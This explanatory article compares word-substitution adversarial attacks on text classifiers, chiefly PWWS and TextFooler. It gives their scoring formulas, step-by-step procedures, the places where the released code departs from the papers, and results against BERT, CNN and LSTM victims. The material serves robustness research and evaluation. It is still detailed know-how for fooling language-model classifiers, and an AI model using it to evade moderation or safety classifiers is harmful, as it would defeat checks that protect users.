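# Word-substitution attacks on text classifiers: PWWS, TextFooler, BERT-Attack and the genetic and particle-swarm attacks compared

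## What a word-substitution attack is and how its success is measured

A word-substitution attack replaces a few words of a text with near-synonyms so that a text classifier gives a wrong answer while a human reader would still give the right one. The altered text is called an adversarial example, and the classifier under attack is called the victim model. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a movie-review classifier correctly labelled the sentence "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" negative. Changing "film" to "films" made the classifier label the sentence positive, though a human reader would still see it as negative.

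A text classifier assigns each text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a review, or world, sports, business or science for a news story. It computes a probability for each label and outputs the most probable one. An attack therefore only has to make a wrong label more probable than the correct one, even by a small margin.

In entailment classification, the input is a premise and a hypothesis, and the label is entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if it conflicts with the premise, and neutral otherwise. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, used the premise "A runner wearing purple strives for the finish line" and the hypothesis "A runner wants to head for the finish line". Their model predicted entailment with 86% confidence. When "runner" was changed to "racer" in the hypothesis,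 it predicted contradiction with 43% confidence, the highest of the three labels. Other substitutions flip the label with high confidence. In an example from Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, changing "Perfect performance by the actor" to "Spotless performance by the actor" moved a sentiment classifier from 99% positive to 100% negative.

The attacker in this literature usually has black-box access. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, describe an attacker who does not know the model's architecture, parameters or training data, and can only submit texts and read the predictions with their confidence scores. Each text submitted is one query. The scores show the attacker which replacements help, even when the predicted label stays the same. For example, if a replacement lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.95 to 0.80, the attacker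 can keep it and replace another word. If the model returned only labels, the attacker could not tell most failed attempts apart.

### From images to words

The idea came from image recognition, where the attacker has two advantages. First, pixel values are continuous, so an attacker who can see inside the model can compute a gradient, which is the direction in which a tiny change to every pixel most increases the model's error. The attacker then changes the pixels slightly in that direction. Second, people can't see such a small change when it is spread over all the pixels.

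Neither advantage carries over to text. Words are discrete, so no word lies a hundredth of the way from "film" to another word. Language models convert each word into a vector of numbers, and one can compute a gradient for that vector. But as Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) point out in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, the shifted vector will hardly ever be the vector of an actual word. Replacing every word with a close neighbour also fails because, as Alzantot and colleagues observe, the resulting sentence looks odd to readers. Any changed word is also visible to someone who compares the two texts.

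So attacks on text need a different standard. The reader may notice the change but must still give the text its original label. This standard is weaker than invisibility and harder to check. In *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019) give the example of a model that identifies gender. An attacker who changes "she" to "he" will alter the prediction, but the attack is invalid because the true answer has changed too. Even a substitution that preserves the meaning can change the correct label. Morris and colleagues note in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples* that replacing "why" with "wherefore" does this when the task is to tell modern from early modern English.

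Adversarial attacks on image classifiers date from 2013. By 2016 researchers were attacking text models with gradient methods, which needed full access to the model and often produced incoherent sentences. Other attacks added distracting sentences to a passage (2017) or misspelled its words (2018), though a spell checker can correct many of the misspellings. Five black-box attacks that replace whole words followed within about two years. Alzantot and colleagues published the genetic attack in 2018. Three more appeared in 2019: PWWS (probability weighted word saliency) from Ren and colleagues, TextFooler from Jin and colleagues, and the particle-swarm attack from Zang and colleagues. Li, Ma and colleagues published the fifth, BERT-Attack, in 2020.

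### The four parts of an attack

*TextAttack*, a software library that re-implements these attacks, describes each as a combination of four parts.

The goal is a test on the model's output. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives a particular wrong label. With only two labels, these are the same. The transformation proposes candidates, the words that may replace an original word. Constraints are yes-or-no tests that an altered text must pass, such as a minimum similarity to the original. The search method decides which words to change, in what order and to what. Greedy search makes the best single change available at each step and never revises it. Population search keeps many altered texts at once and improves them over successive rounds.

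The table shows how *TextAttack*, by Morris and colleagues, sorts the five attacks. WordNet is an English database that groups synonyms, and HowNet is a knowledge base that breaks word meanings into about 2,000 basic units.

| Attack | Source of candidates | Constraints | Search method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic (2018) | Counter-fitted embeddings | Share of words changed, word-vector distance, language-model score | Genetic algorithm |
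| PWWS (2019) | WordNet | None listed | Greedy, by word importance |
| TextFooler (2019) | Counter-fitted embeddings | Word-vector distance, part of speech, sentence similarity | Greedy, by word importance |
| Particle swarm (2019) | HowNet | None listed | Particle swarm |
| BERT-Attack (2020) | BERT's own word predictions | Sentence similarity, number of words changed | Greedy, by word importance |

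The library also prevents every attack from replacing stop words, common function words such as "the". An attack marked "None listed" may still restrict its substitutions. Zang and colleagues, for instance, accept only candidates with the same part of speech as the original word, but they apply this rule while collecting candidates rather than as a separate test afterwards. Whether a rule counts as part of candidate selection or as a constraint is therefore partly a matter of convention. The search space consists of the candidates that satisfy the constraints, and the search method chooses among them.

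How large is it? Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, give a formula which is easy to derive. Take a text of W words, each with T candidates. At every position there are T + 1 options, since the attacker may use one of the candidates or leave the word alone. The choices are independent, so there are (T + 1)^W combinations, and one of them is the unchanged original. That leaves

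(T + 1)^W − 1

altered texts. For a sentence of 20 words with 5 candidates each, this comes to 6^20 − 1, or about 3.66 × 10^15. At a thousand queries a second, trying them all would take some 116,000 years. For a review of 215 words the figure is around 2 × 10^167.

Constraints reduce the number of texts an attack can search. Suppose a 20-word text has five possible substitutes for each word, and the attacker may change at most a quarter of the words, which is five. There are C(20, k) ways to choose k positions and 5^k ways to fill them, and summing over k from 1 to 5 gives about 52 million texts. With a limit of two words, there are only 4,850, few enough to try one by one. Yoo and colleagues stress that a larger search space, which amounts to a looser definition of an acceptable text, makes it more likely that some text in it fools the model. A high success rate may therefore reflect a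 clever search or loose constraints, and readers can't tell which from the rate alone.

### Finding synonyms and checking the result

Two of the five attacks take their candidates from counter-fitted embeddings. An embedding represents each word as a vector, and the usual training methods place words close together when they occur in similar contexts, as antonyms do. In GloVe, a widely used set of vectors, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" are "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive". Replacing "expensive" with "inexpensive" in a restaurant review would change the review's meaning.

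Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, repair the vectors after training. They define the distance between two words as d = 1 − cos, where cos is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, and then minimise the sum of three penalties:

- for each pair of known antonyms, max(0, 1 − d), which pushes the two apart until they are at right angles;
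- for each pair of known synonyms, max(0, d), which pulls them together;
- for each pair of words that were close neighbours to begin with, max(0, d − d₀), where d₀ is their old distance, so that the rest of the space keeps its shape.

Existing dictionaries supplied 31,828 synonym pairs and 12,802 antonym pairs. After the vectors were adjusted using these pairs, the neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford", the last of which is not a synonym. On SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people have ranked by similarity, the GloVe vectors' rank correlation with the human ranking rose from 0.41 to 0.58, still below the average human annotator's 0.78. Each word also has a single vector, whatever its sense in a given sentence. Attacks that use these vectors therefore add further checks.

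One check compares parts of speech. A program called a tagger labels each word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on, and the attack keeps a candidate only if its tag matches the original word's. This would remove "afford" as a replacement for "expensive". The check is coarse, though. If the tags do not separate singular from plural, "films" passes as a replacement for "film".

The other check compares whole sentences by means of the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), a model from Cer, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Sentence Encoder*. It converts a sentence into a vector of 512 numbers, and the cosine of the angle between two such vectors serves as a score of how alike the sentences are. Cer and colleagues found that a score based on the angle itself worked better on average:

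similarity = 1 − arccos(cos) / π

Angular similarity and cosine similarity are easy to confuse. An angular similarity of 0.9, the minimum that Yoo and colleagues set, corresponds to a cosine of about 0.95, while a cosine of 0.9 is an angular similarity of only 0.86. A threshold of 0.9 is therefore stricter in a study that uses angular similarity than in one that uses cosine. Scores from the two versions of USE correlated at 0.72 and 0.78 with human ratings of sentence similarity, so USE is a useful filter but will let some changes of meaning through.

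### Victim models and datasets

The early studies mostly attacked three kinds of classifier, and the ones Jin and colleagues trained are typical. A word CNN (convolutional neural network) slides filters over short windows of text, here three, four or five words wide, to detect informative phrases wherever they occur. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes the words in order and keeps a running summary. BERT, which Google released in 2018, relates all the words in a text to one another at once. Google first trained it to predict hidden words in a very large body of text, and users then fine-tune it, or train it further, on their own task. The BERT model in these experiments has 110 million parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards. Before any attack, the word CNN classified 79.9% of short movie reviews correctly, the LSTM 82.2% and BERT 85.8%.

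Six datasets recur. The lengths are those of Jin and colleagues.

| Dataset | Task | Labels | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | Sentiment of single sentences from movie reviews | 2 | 20 |
| AG News | Topic of news items | 4 | 43 |
| Yelp | Sentiment of customer reviews | 2 | 152 |
| IMDB | Sentiment of full movie reviews | 2 | 215 |
| SNLI | Entailment, sentences based on image captions | 3 | 8 |
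| MultiNLI | Entailment, speech, fiction and government reports | 3 | 11 |

The entailment figures are small because they count only the hypothesis, the part attackers usually alter. Li and colleagues report premise lengths of 18 words for SNLI and 21 for MultiNLI. Reported lengths for the same data also differ between groups. Ren and colleagues give 325.6 words for IMDB and 278.6 for AG News. Their AG News figure is so far from 43 that the two groups can hardly have counted the same thing.

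A text's length affects how much of it one replacement changes, as well as the size of the search space. One word is an eighth of an average SNLI hypothesis and less than half a per cent of an average IMDB review. If an attacker may change at most a quarter of the words, that limit allows two replacements in the hypothesis and more than fifty in the review.

### The measures

After-attack accuracy is the share of test texts that the victim model still classifies correctly after the attack. Texts that the model misclassified before the attack also count as errors. The attack success rate is the share of attacked texts for which the attack finds a version that the model misclassifies. It normally excludes texts that were already misclassified, since there is no reason to attack them.

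If one knows the original accuracy, one can convert either measure into the other. Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler brought BERT's accuracy on MR down from 86.0% to 11.5%. Of every 1,000 texts, then, the model classified 860 correctly before the attack and 115 after it, so the attack succeeded on 745 of 860:

(86.0 − 11.5) / 86.0 = 86.6%

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples* (Morris et al.) lists exactly this success rate for the same attack, model and dataset. Subtracting 11.5 from 100 would have given 88.5%, which counts some of the model's own mistakes as successful attacks. The gap between the two figures grows as the victim model's original accuracy falls.

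An attack's success rate also depends on the limits beyond which a study counts it as failed. Looser limits raise the rate without improving the attack. Alzantot and colleagues counted an attack as failed if it had not succeeded after 20 rounds of search or if it changed more than a fixed share of the text's words, 20% for reviews and 25% for entailment. Zang and colleagues discarded altered texts with more than 25% of their words changed.

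The modification rate is the share of a text's words that the attack changed. A lower rate is considered better because fewer changes usually do less harm to the meaning, though one bad substitution can reverse a sentence's meaning.

The number of queries to the classifier measures an attack's efficiency. It matters to a real attacker, who may have to pay for each query or avoid drawing attention, and to anyone who wants to generate thousands of altered texts for training. Yoo and colleagues use it as a stand-in for running time, but it leaves out the attacker's own computing, such as running a sentence encoder or a second language model to check candidates.

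USE similarity is also used to score the finished text. This is somewhat circular for TextFooler and BERT-Attack, which both reject texts below a USE threshold and so will naturally score well. Jin and colleagues also found that the score is stable only for texts longer than about ten words, which makes it doubtful for most entailment hypotheses.

Researchers use perplexity to estimate fluency. A language model, often GPT-2, assigns each word a probability given the words before it, and perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. A perplexity of 100 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words. Awkward substitutions raise perplexity, but it also varies between datasets. Across the three attacks tested by Zang and colleagues, altered IMDB reviews scored between 89 and 124, while altered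 sentences from SST-2, a set of short movie-review sentences, scored between 277 and 320. A raw perplexity is therefore of little use outside its own dataset, and Yoo and colleagues instead report the percentage change from the original text.

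## PWWS: ordering words by saliency and by the effect of their best synonym

PWWS, which Ren and colleagues published in July 2019, replaces words one at a time until the victim model's label changes. Before replacing anything, the attack determines which synonym for each word would most weaken the model's prediction and how early to replace that word. Researchers still use PWWS as a standard test. For instance, *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) reports results against PWWS, TextFooler and one other attack, and explains this choice by TextAttack's limited support for newer methods.

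### Synonyms from WordNet

WordNet has a separate set of synonyms for each meaning, so a word with several meanings belongs to several sets. *WordNet* (Miller, 1995) reports that the database contains more than 118,000 word forms, of which about 40% have at least one synonym and about 17% have more than one meaning. The database leaves out prepositions, pronouns and determiners.

PWWS cannot replace a word that has no synonym in WordNet, so gaps in WordNet shrink its search space. Zang and colleagues found no WordNet synonym for "pie" or for many proper nouns. On their three datasets, WordNet had between 3.1 and 3.6 substitutes per word on average.

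Words with several meanings cause a more serious problem. WordNet lists a word's meanings but cannot pick the one that fits a sentence, which Miller described as an unmet requirement. PWWS pools the synonyms from all of a word's meanings. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, give the example of a film review that reads "I highly recommend it". "Recommend" has the synonym "commend" when it means praising something, and "urge" and "advocate" when it means pushing for something. PWWS treats all three as equally good candidates. One of Ren and colleagues' altered texts changes "My Little Pony" to "My Little Jigger", presumably because a pony is also a small glass for spirits.

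Matching parts of speech would not solve this, since "recommend" and "urge" are both verbs. OpenAttack, another software library of attacks, looks up only synonyms with the right part of speech but still merges those from all of a word's meanings. Verbs are the most exposed to this problem, with an average of 2.17 meanings each in WordNet 3.0, compared with 1.24 for nouns, according to its statistics page, *wnstats*.

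To measure how often this problem occurs, Chiang and Lee took 4,140 news items that PWWS had altered to fool a BERT classifier and sorted the 26,600 replaced words by type. Of the substitutes, 20.2% were synonyms in the sense the original sentence used, 75.4% were synonyms in a different sense, and about 3.8% were other forms of the same word, such as a noun for a verb. A program guessed the intended sense of each word, and its mistakes will have affected these shares. Chiang and Lee also count every substitute from the wrong sense as invalid, which is too strict if the only question is whether a reader would still give the right label. For example, a reader would still recognize "I highly urge it" as praise, despite the bad English.

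WordNet's synonyms also tend to be rare words. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues ran PWWS against RoBERTa in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020). In one sentence, PWWS turned "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" into an "impertinent odoriferous" one, and the model's prediction went from 99.9% positive to 56.3% negative. On IMDB, a typical substitute was about seven times rarer in the training data than the word it replaced, even excluding substitutes that never occurred there. When Mozes and colleagues picked words and synonyms at random, the substitutes were about 25 times rarer, so the rarity comes from WordNet and not from the search for damaging synonyms.

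### Swapping named entities

WordNet has few synonyms for names, so PWWS adds one extra candidate for each named entity. Named entities are the people, places and organisations in a text, and Ren and colleagues also count numbers. The candidate is the most frequent entity of the same type among those that do not occur in texts of the true class. For numbers in a negative film review, this was 7. However, at least one negative review in the data very likely contained a 7, and Ren and colleagues elsewhere describe it as the most frequent number in the positive class, which is probably what their program computed.

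The attacker needs a collection of labelled texts to find such entities, and black-box access does not provide one. TextAttack therefore omits the entity swap, so later results from that library cover only synonym substitution.

Two examples from Ren and colleagues cast doubt on their claim that an entity swap changes the meaning only slightly. In the first, a hostile reviewer "gave this movie 1/10" because that was the lowest mark available. PWWS replaced "1/10" with "7", and a CNN went from more than 80% confident that the review was negative to 90% confident that it was positive. A reader would still call the review negative, because it also complains that the film makes no sense. But a rating is good evidence of what a reviewer thinks, so a model that gives weight to a higher rating is not making an obvious mistake. In the second, the reviewer complains that a tame film received an 18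 certificate. PWWS changed the 18 to 7, which removes the point of the complaint.

Whether a swap is acceptable depends on the task. *What's in a Name?* (2020) tests models by exchanging names of the same type. One of its grammar-correction examples places Port Said in China instead of Egypt, which doesn't affect which corrections are right. But when the task is to classify news by topic, replacing a company in a business story with a football club does make the story more about sport. PWWS is especially prone to such swaps because it looks for entities that are typical of the other classes.

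### The score

Here x is the original text, wᵢ is its i-th word, and P(y | x) is the probability the victim model gives to the true label y. The attack has four steps.

1. **Find the best synonym.** For each candidate of wᵢ, submit the text with only that word replaced. Keep the candidate that lowers the probability of the true label most, and record the drop, ΔPᵢ = P(y | x) − P(y | x with the best synonym).
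2. **Measure the saliency.** Submit the text with wᵢ set to "unknown", the marker that models use for words outside their vocabulary. The saliency is Sᵢ = P(y | x) − P(y | x with wᵢ unknown).
3. **Compute the score.** Hᵢ = softmax(S)ᵢ × ΔPᵢ, where softmax(S)ᵢ = exp(Sᵢ) / Σₖ exp(Sₖ).
4. **Replace.** Go through the words from the highest H to the lowest, putting in each word's best synonym, and stop as soon as the label changes.

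Saliency measures how much the model relies on the original word, and ΔP measures how much the best synonym lowers the probability of the true class. The two can differ widely, since a model may rely heavily on "excellent" but give nearly the same prediction when any of its synonyms replaces it.

In an invented example, a model labels a review negative with probability 0.90. Replacing "tedious" with the unknown-word token lowers the probability to 0.60, while replacing it with its best synonym, "irksome", lowers it to 0.70. Replacing "film" with the unknown-word token lowers the probability only to 0.88, but its best synonym, "flick", lowers it to 0.65.

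| Word | Saliency S | Best drop ΔP | exp(S) | exp(S) × ΔP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tedious | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.35 | 0.270 |
| film | 0.02 | 0.25 | 1.02 | 0.255 |

The softmax divides both weights by the same sum, so ranking the words by the last column gives the same order. The attack replaces "tedious" first, although "film" has the larger drop. This lowers the probability to 0.70, but the label is still negative, so the attack replaces "film" as well. If the two drops add up, the probability falls to 0.45 and the label changes.

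The saliency only just decided the order here. For any two words i and j, the ratio of their weights is

exp(Sᵢ) / exp(Sⱼ) = exp(Sᵢ − Sⱼ)

In the example this ratio is exp(0.28), or about 1.32, so PWWS would have replaced "film" first if its drop had been larger than 0.265. The ratio can't exceed e, or about 2.72, because both saliencies start from the same probability P(y | x) and so differ by at most 1. Most differences are far smaller, especially in long reviews, where losing a single word hardly affects a confident model. If all the saliencies lie within 0.05 of one another, the weights differ by about 5% at most, and PWWS ranks words almost entirely by the drop.

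Yoo and colleagues summarise the score as saliency times drop, without the softmax, which would give quite different results. "Tedious" would score 0.060 and "film" 0.005, so saliency would dominate. TextAttack's code does apply the softmax.

### Cost and rigidity

PWWS makes most of its queries before the first replacement. It needs one query for the original text, one for each word's saliency and one for every candidate of every word. For a sentence of 20 words with five candidates each, that is 1 + 20 + 100 = 121 queries. The first replacement needs no further query because PWWS has already measured its effect, but each later replacement needs one more. This is a lot of queries for a greedy attack. An attack that ranks words by saliency alone tries a word's candidates only when it reaches that word. If two replacements are enough, it needs 31 queries, while PWWS needs 122.

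PWWS also relies on measurements that go out of date. It measures every drop by changing a single word of the original text, but makes each later replacement in a text that has already been changed. A synonym that caused a large drop on its own may then have little effect, or even push the model back towards the true label, but PWWS keeps it anyway. If replacing the first and third words on the list would fool the model but replacing all three would not, PWWS misses the solution, because it never skips a word or undoes a change. The version that Yoo and colleagues tested is slightly more flexible. It keeps the order fixed but chooses each word's synonym when it reaches that word.

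### Results against simpler orderings

Ren and colleagues compared PWWS with four simpler attacks that also take their synonyms from WordNet. The random attack replaces words with randomly chosen synonyms. The gradient attack needs access to the model's internals, because it uses the gradient to estimate which synonym will change the output most. The other two use each word's best synonym, as PWWS does, but one replaces words in text order and the other in order of saliency. The table gives after-attack accuracy in per cent, with the modification rate in brackets. Yahoo! Answers is a question-and-answer dataset with ten topic labels.

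| Dataset and model | Before | Random | Gradient | Text order | Saliency | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, word CNN | 86.55 | 45.36 (22.01) | 37.43 (20.53) | 10.00 (15.06) | 9.64 (14.38) | 5.50 (3.81) |
| IMDB, LSTM | 84.86 | 37.79 (17.77) | 14.57 (12.61) | 3.57 (4.34) | 3.93 (4.68) | 2.00 (3.38) |
| AG News, character CNN | 89.70 | 67.80 (27.43) | 72.14 (27.73) | 58.50 (26.46) | 62.45 (21.94) | 56.30 (18.93) |
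| AG News, word CNN | 90.56 | 74.13 (22.22) | 73.63 (22.09) | 60.70 (20.28) | 59.70 (20.21) | 56.72 (16.76) |
| Yahoo, LSTM | 92.00 | 74.50 (40.86) | 73.80 (41.09) | 62.50 (37.14) | 62.50 (39.75) | 53.00 (35.10) |
| Yahoo, word CNN | 96.01 | 82.09 (31.68) | 80.10 (31.29) | 69.15 (30.06) | 66.67 (30.42) | 57.71 (25.43) |

PWWS did best in every row, on both measures. The largest fall in accuracy was 82.86 points, for the LSTM on IMDB. Ren and colleagues' introduction gives a maximum of 84.03, which matches none of these results.

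Most of the drop in accuracy comes from choosing the best synonym. Against the CNN on IMDB, replacing words in text order with their best synonyms left 10.00% accuracy, compared with 45.36% for random replacement. Using the PWWS order lowered accuracy by only another 4.5 points, but it cut the share of words changed from 15.06% to 3.81%, or from about 49 words to about 12 in a review of average length. The gradient attack did poorly even though it had full access to the model. A gradient describes the effect of very small changes to a word's vector, and a synonym's vector may be far from the original word's.

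Ranking words by saliency alone was hardly better than replacing them in text order. It did better against three of the six models, the same against one and worse against two. The advantage of PWWS probably comes from ranking words by the drop their best synonym causes, because the softmax gives saliency so little weight. Ren and colleagues did not test the drop alone, so we can't tell from their experiments whether saliency contributes anything.

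Mozes and colleagues compared PWWS with an attack that also uses the best synonym but picks words at random. The order made little difference on IMDB, where the CNN's accuracy fell to 10.2% under PWWS and 14.0% under random order, and RoBERTa's fell to 41.0% and 41.5%. It mattered more on the short sentences of SST-2, where PWWS reduced the CNN's accuracy to 28.1% and random order only to 50.3%. A long review probably gives the attack so many words to try that a poor order barely weakens it. Yoo and colleagues gave several search methods the same candidates and constraints, and found that PWWS gained a few points over saliency alone but needed many more queries.

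The attack was much weaker on topic classification. The accuracies correspond to success rates of 94% and 98% on IMDB, 37% on AG News, and 40% to 42% on Yahoo. A two-label classifier makes an error once the true label's probability falls below 0.5, but with more labels, the true one can still rank first at 0.4 if the remaining probability is spread over several others. Topics also tend to depend on names and technical nouns, for which WordNet has few synonyms. Some successful attacks put the wrong label only narrowly ahead. In one AG News item, PWWS changed "publishing" to "publication", and the model's prediction changed from business with 91% confidence to science and technology with 34%.

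Ren and colleagues also tested whether texts altered to fool one CNN would fool two other CNNs and an LSTM. The PWWS texts were slightly less effective than those of other attacks against two of these models, which is unsurprising because PWWS had changed so few words. When every attack had to replace 10% of the words, the PWWS texts transferred best, which suggests that the words PWWS ranks highly matter to other models too.

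### The human study

Ren and colleagues hired six workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to test whether people could still classify the altered texts. Each of three groups of texts combined 100 originals with the versions PWWS had made of them to attack one model. The workers labelled each text and rated, from 1 to 5, how likely it was that a machine had modified it.

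| Texts | Version | Model correct | Readers correct | Suspicion (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, word CNN | Original | 99% | 98% | 1.80 |
| | Altered | 22% | 93% | 2.50 |
| IMDB, LSTM | Original | 86% | 93% | 1.70 |
| | Altered | 12% | 88% | 2.08 |
| AG News, character CNN | Original | 81% | 63.9% | 2.62 |
| | Altered | 69% | 58.0% | 2.89 |

On the film reviews, readers' accuracy fell by five points, while the models' fell by more than seventy. This supports the claim that people can usually still tell whether an altered review is positive or negative, but not Ren and colleagues' broader conclusion that the changes are hard for people to perceive. Readers were more suspicious of the altered texts in all three groups, and six people are too few to show how readers in general would react. The AG News results are weaker still. The model classified 69% of the altered items correctly, so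 most of those the workers read were failed attacks. The workers also got more than a third of the original items wrong, which makes them a poor standard for judging the altered ones.

Long reviews are also an easy case, since a reader confused by one odd word has hundreds of others to go by. On the short sentences of SST-2, Zang and colleagues found that people correctly labelled 90% of the originals, but only 72% of the sentences that PWWS had altered to fool an LSTM and 66.5% of those altered to fool BERT. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 people about reviews of various lengths. The participants correctly labelled 88.8% of the originals and 74.8% of the PWWS texts. Dyrmishi and colleagues generated these texts with TextAttack, which omits the entity swap, so WordNet's synonyms must account for the whole drop.

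## TextFooler: ranking words by deletion and filtering synonyms by similarity

PWWS tests every synonym of every word before it makes its first change. TextFooler first deletes each word in turn to measure how much the victim model relies on it. It then works through the words from most to least important, testing synonyms only for those it reaches. Jin and colleagues posted the attack in July 2019, the same month as PWWS, and did not compare the two.

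TextFooler also has far more synonyms to choose from, with up to 50 per word from counter-fitted embeddings compared with three or four from WordNet. Many of the embedding-based synonyms are poor, so the quality of the altered texts depends heavily on the filters that remove them.

Jin and colleagues want an altered text to meet three requirements: people should give it the same label as the original, it should mean the same, and it should read naturally. Their formal definition covers only the meaning:

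F(X′) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X′, X) ≥ ε

Here X is the original text, X′ the altered text, F the label the model assigns, Sim a similarity score, and ε the lowest score allowed.

### The importance score

Write P(Y | X) for the probability that the model gives the true label Y, and X∖w for the text without the word w. If the model still predicts Y after the deletion, the importance of w is the drop in that probability:

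I(w) = P(Y | X) − P(Y | X∖w)

If the deletion flips the prediction to another label Z, the score also includes what Z gained:

I(w) = [P(Y | X) − P(Y | X∖w)] + [P(Z | X∖w) − P(Z | X)]

Suppose a model gives a positive review a probability of 0.70 for positive and 0.30 for negative, and deleting one word changes these to 0.40 and 0.60. The probability of the true label fell by 0.30 and that of the new label rose by 0.30, so the word scores 0.60.

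With only two labels, the extra term doubles the score of each word whose deletion flips the label, but it never changes the order of the words. Only those deletions take the true label's probability below 0.5, so those words already have larger drops than the rest.

With more labels, the term can change the ranking. Suppose a model gives a news item a probability of 0.70 for business, the true label, and 0.10 for each of three other topics. Deleting one word lowers business to 0.40 and raises the others to 0.20 each, so the label stays the same and the word scores 0.30. Deleting another word lowers business to 0.42 and raises science to 0.48, so the label flips and the word scores 0.28 + 0.38 = 0.66. TextFooler will replace the second word first, although deleting it lowered the probability of the true label less.

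The program that Jin and colleagues released on GitHub replaces each word with an out-of-vocabulary marker instead of deleting it, much as PWWS does to measure saliency. A GitHub user who pointed this out worried that BERT would split the marker into four pieces, which might affect how it processes the other words. The person who replied had tried both methods and found no obvious difference. In practice, TextFooler ranks words by something very close to the saliency in PWWS, but leaves out the other half of the PWWS score, the drop caused by the best synonym.

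After ranking the words, TextFooler drops those on the stop-word lists of two language-processing libraries. Jin and colleagues do this to protect the grammar, but it also protects some of the meaning. The list in TextAttack, which its developers took from the released program, includes "not", "no", "never" and "nothing", so the attack cannot reverse a sentence's meaning by replacing one of them. The list does not include "hardly". In an example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler changed "always watchable yet hardly memorable" to "always watchable yet just memorable". BERT's prediction went from 84% negative to almost 100% positive, which is understandable because the replacement changed the meaning.

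### Choosing a replacement

TextFooler then goes through the remaining words from the most to the least important. For each word it takes these steps:

1. Find the 50 words whose counter-fitted vectors have the highest cosine with the word's own vector, and discard any whose cosine is below a threshold δ.
2. Discard candidates that a tagger labels as a different part of speech.
3. Put each remaining candidate into the text, and discard it if the USE similarity is not above ε.
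4. Submit the texts that are left to the victim model.
5. If any of them changes the label, choose the one most similar to the original text and stop. If none does, keep the candidate that lowers the probability of the true label most, and go on to the next word.

If no candidate lowers the probability, TextFooler leaves the word alone. The attack fails if it runs out of words.

Unlike PWWS, TextFooler tests candidates with the earlier replacements in place and accepts only those that help the attack. Its ranking can still go out of date because it scores the words only once. It also does not return to a word it has already replaced.

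The ranking also does not depend on whether a word has effective synonyms. In the invented review in the section on PWWS, TextFooler would rank "tedious" far above "film" and test all the surviving candidates for "tedious" first, although "film" had the more damaging synonym.

In its last step, TextFooler puts similarity to the original text ahead of how confident the model is in the wrong label, so some of its altered texts barely fool the model. In another example from Morris and colleagues, BERT had labelled a review positive with 99.1% confidence. After TextFooler replaced "riveting" with "scintillating" and "send" with "dispatched", BERT labelled it negative with 51.2% confidence.

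### Where the code departs from the description

Jin and colleagues report a word threshold δ of 0.7, which they say balances variety and similarity. Morris and colleagues report 0.5 instead. TextAttack's developers also arrived at 0.5 by analysing the released code and running tests, and they use that value in their own implementation. The version of Jin and colleagues' paper published at the AAAI conference in 2020 still gives 0.7.

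A cosine threshold of 0.7 allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees between two word vectors, and a threshold of 0.5 allows up to 60 degrees. The lower threshold matters most for words with few close neighbours, because it lets the attack fill its 50 places with more distant ones. In a stricter variant called TFAdjusted, Morris and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.9.

The sentence filter has a more serious inconsistency. Jin and colleagues write that they compare each new text with the original, but their printed algorithm compares it with the current altered text, which already contains the earlier replacements. The algorithm uses the original only to choose among candidates that have changed the label. TextAttack has a setting for this choice, and its version of TextFooler follows the printed algorithm.

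Only a comparison with the original prevents gradual drift. Otherwise, each replacement can pass the test while the text moves further and further from where it started. The size of the risk depends on ε, which Jin and colleagues describe only as preset. According to TextAttack, the code requires

1 − θ ≥ 0.5

where θ is the angle between the two sentence vectors in radians. One step can therefore turn the vector by as much as 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees, which is a cosine of 0.88. In the worst case the steps all go in the same direction. The cosine with the original could then fall to 0.54 after two replacements and 0.07 after three, and every replacement would have passed.

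That formula also contains a mistake. It leaves out the division by π in angular similarity, which made the filter stricter. With the division, a threshold of 0.5 would allow an angle of 90 degrees and exclude almost nothing. Without it, the threshold corresponds to an angular similarity of 1 − 0.5/π, or about 0.84, which is the figure TextAttack uses.

TextAttack's version of the filter compares only the 15 words around each replacement, which makes the check more sensitive in long reviews, where a single word hardly affects the vector of the whole text. It skips the check if the text is shorter than 15 words. The average SNLI hypothesis has 8 words, so if the original program applied the same rule to hypotheses, it made most of its SNLI replacements without checking sentence similarity.

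Nouns and verbs can replace each other in TextAttack's version too, although Jin and colleagues describe a filter that requires the same part of speech.

### Results

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 test examples from each dataset. These are the results for BERT. Fake News is a set of articles averaging 885 words, which the model classifies as real or fake.

| Dataset | Accuracy before (%) | After-attack accuracy (%) | Words changed (%) | Similarity | Queries |
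|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.0 | 11.5 | 16.7 | 0.65 | 166 |
| IMDB | 90.9 | 13.6 | 6.1 | 0.86 | 1,134 |
| Yelp | 97.0 | 6.6 | 13.9 | 0.74 | 827 |
| AG News | 94.2 | 12.5 | 22.0 | 0.57 | 357 |
| Fake News | 97.8 | 19.3 | 11.7 | 0.76 | 4,403 |
| SNLI | 89.4 | 4.0 | 18.5 | 0.45 | 60 |
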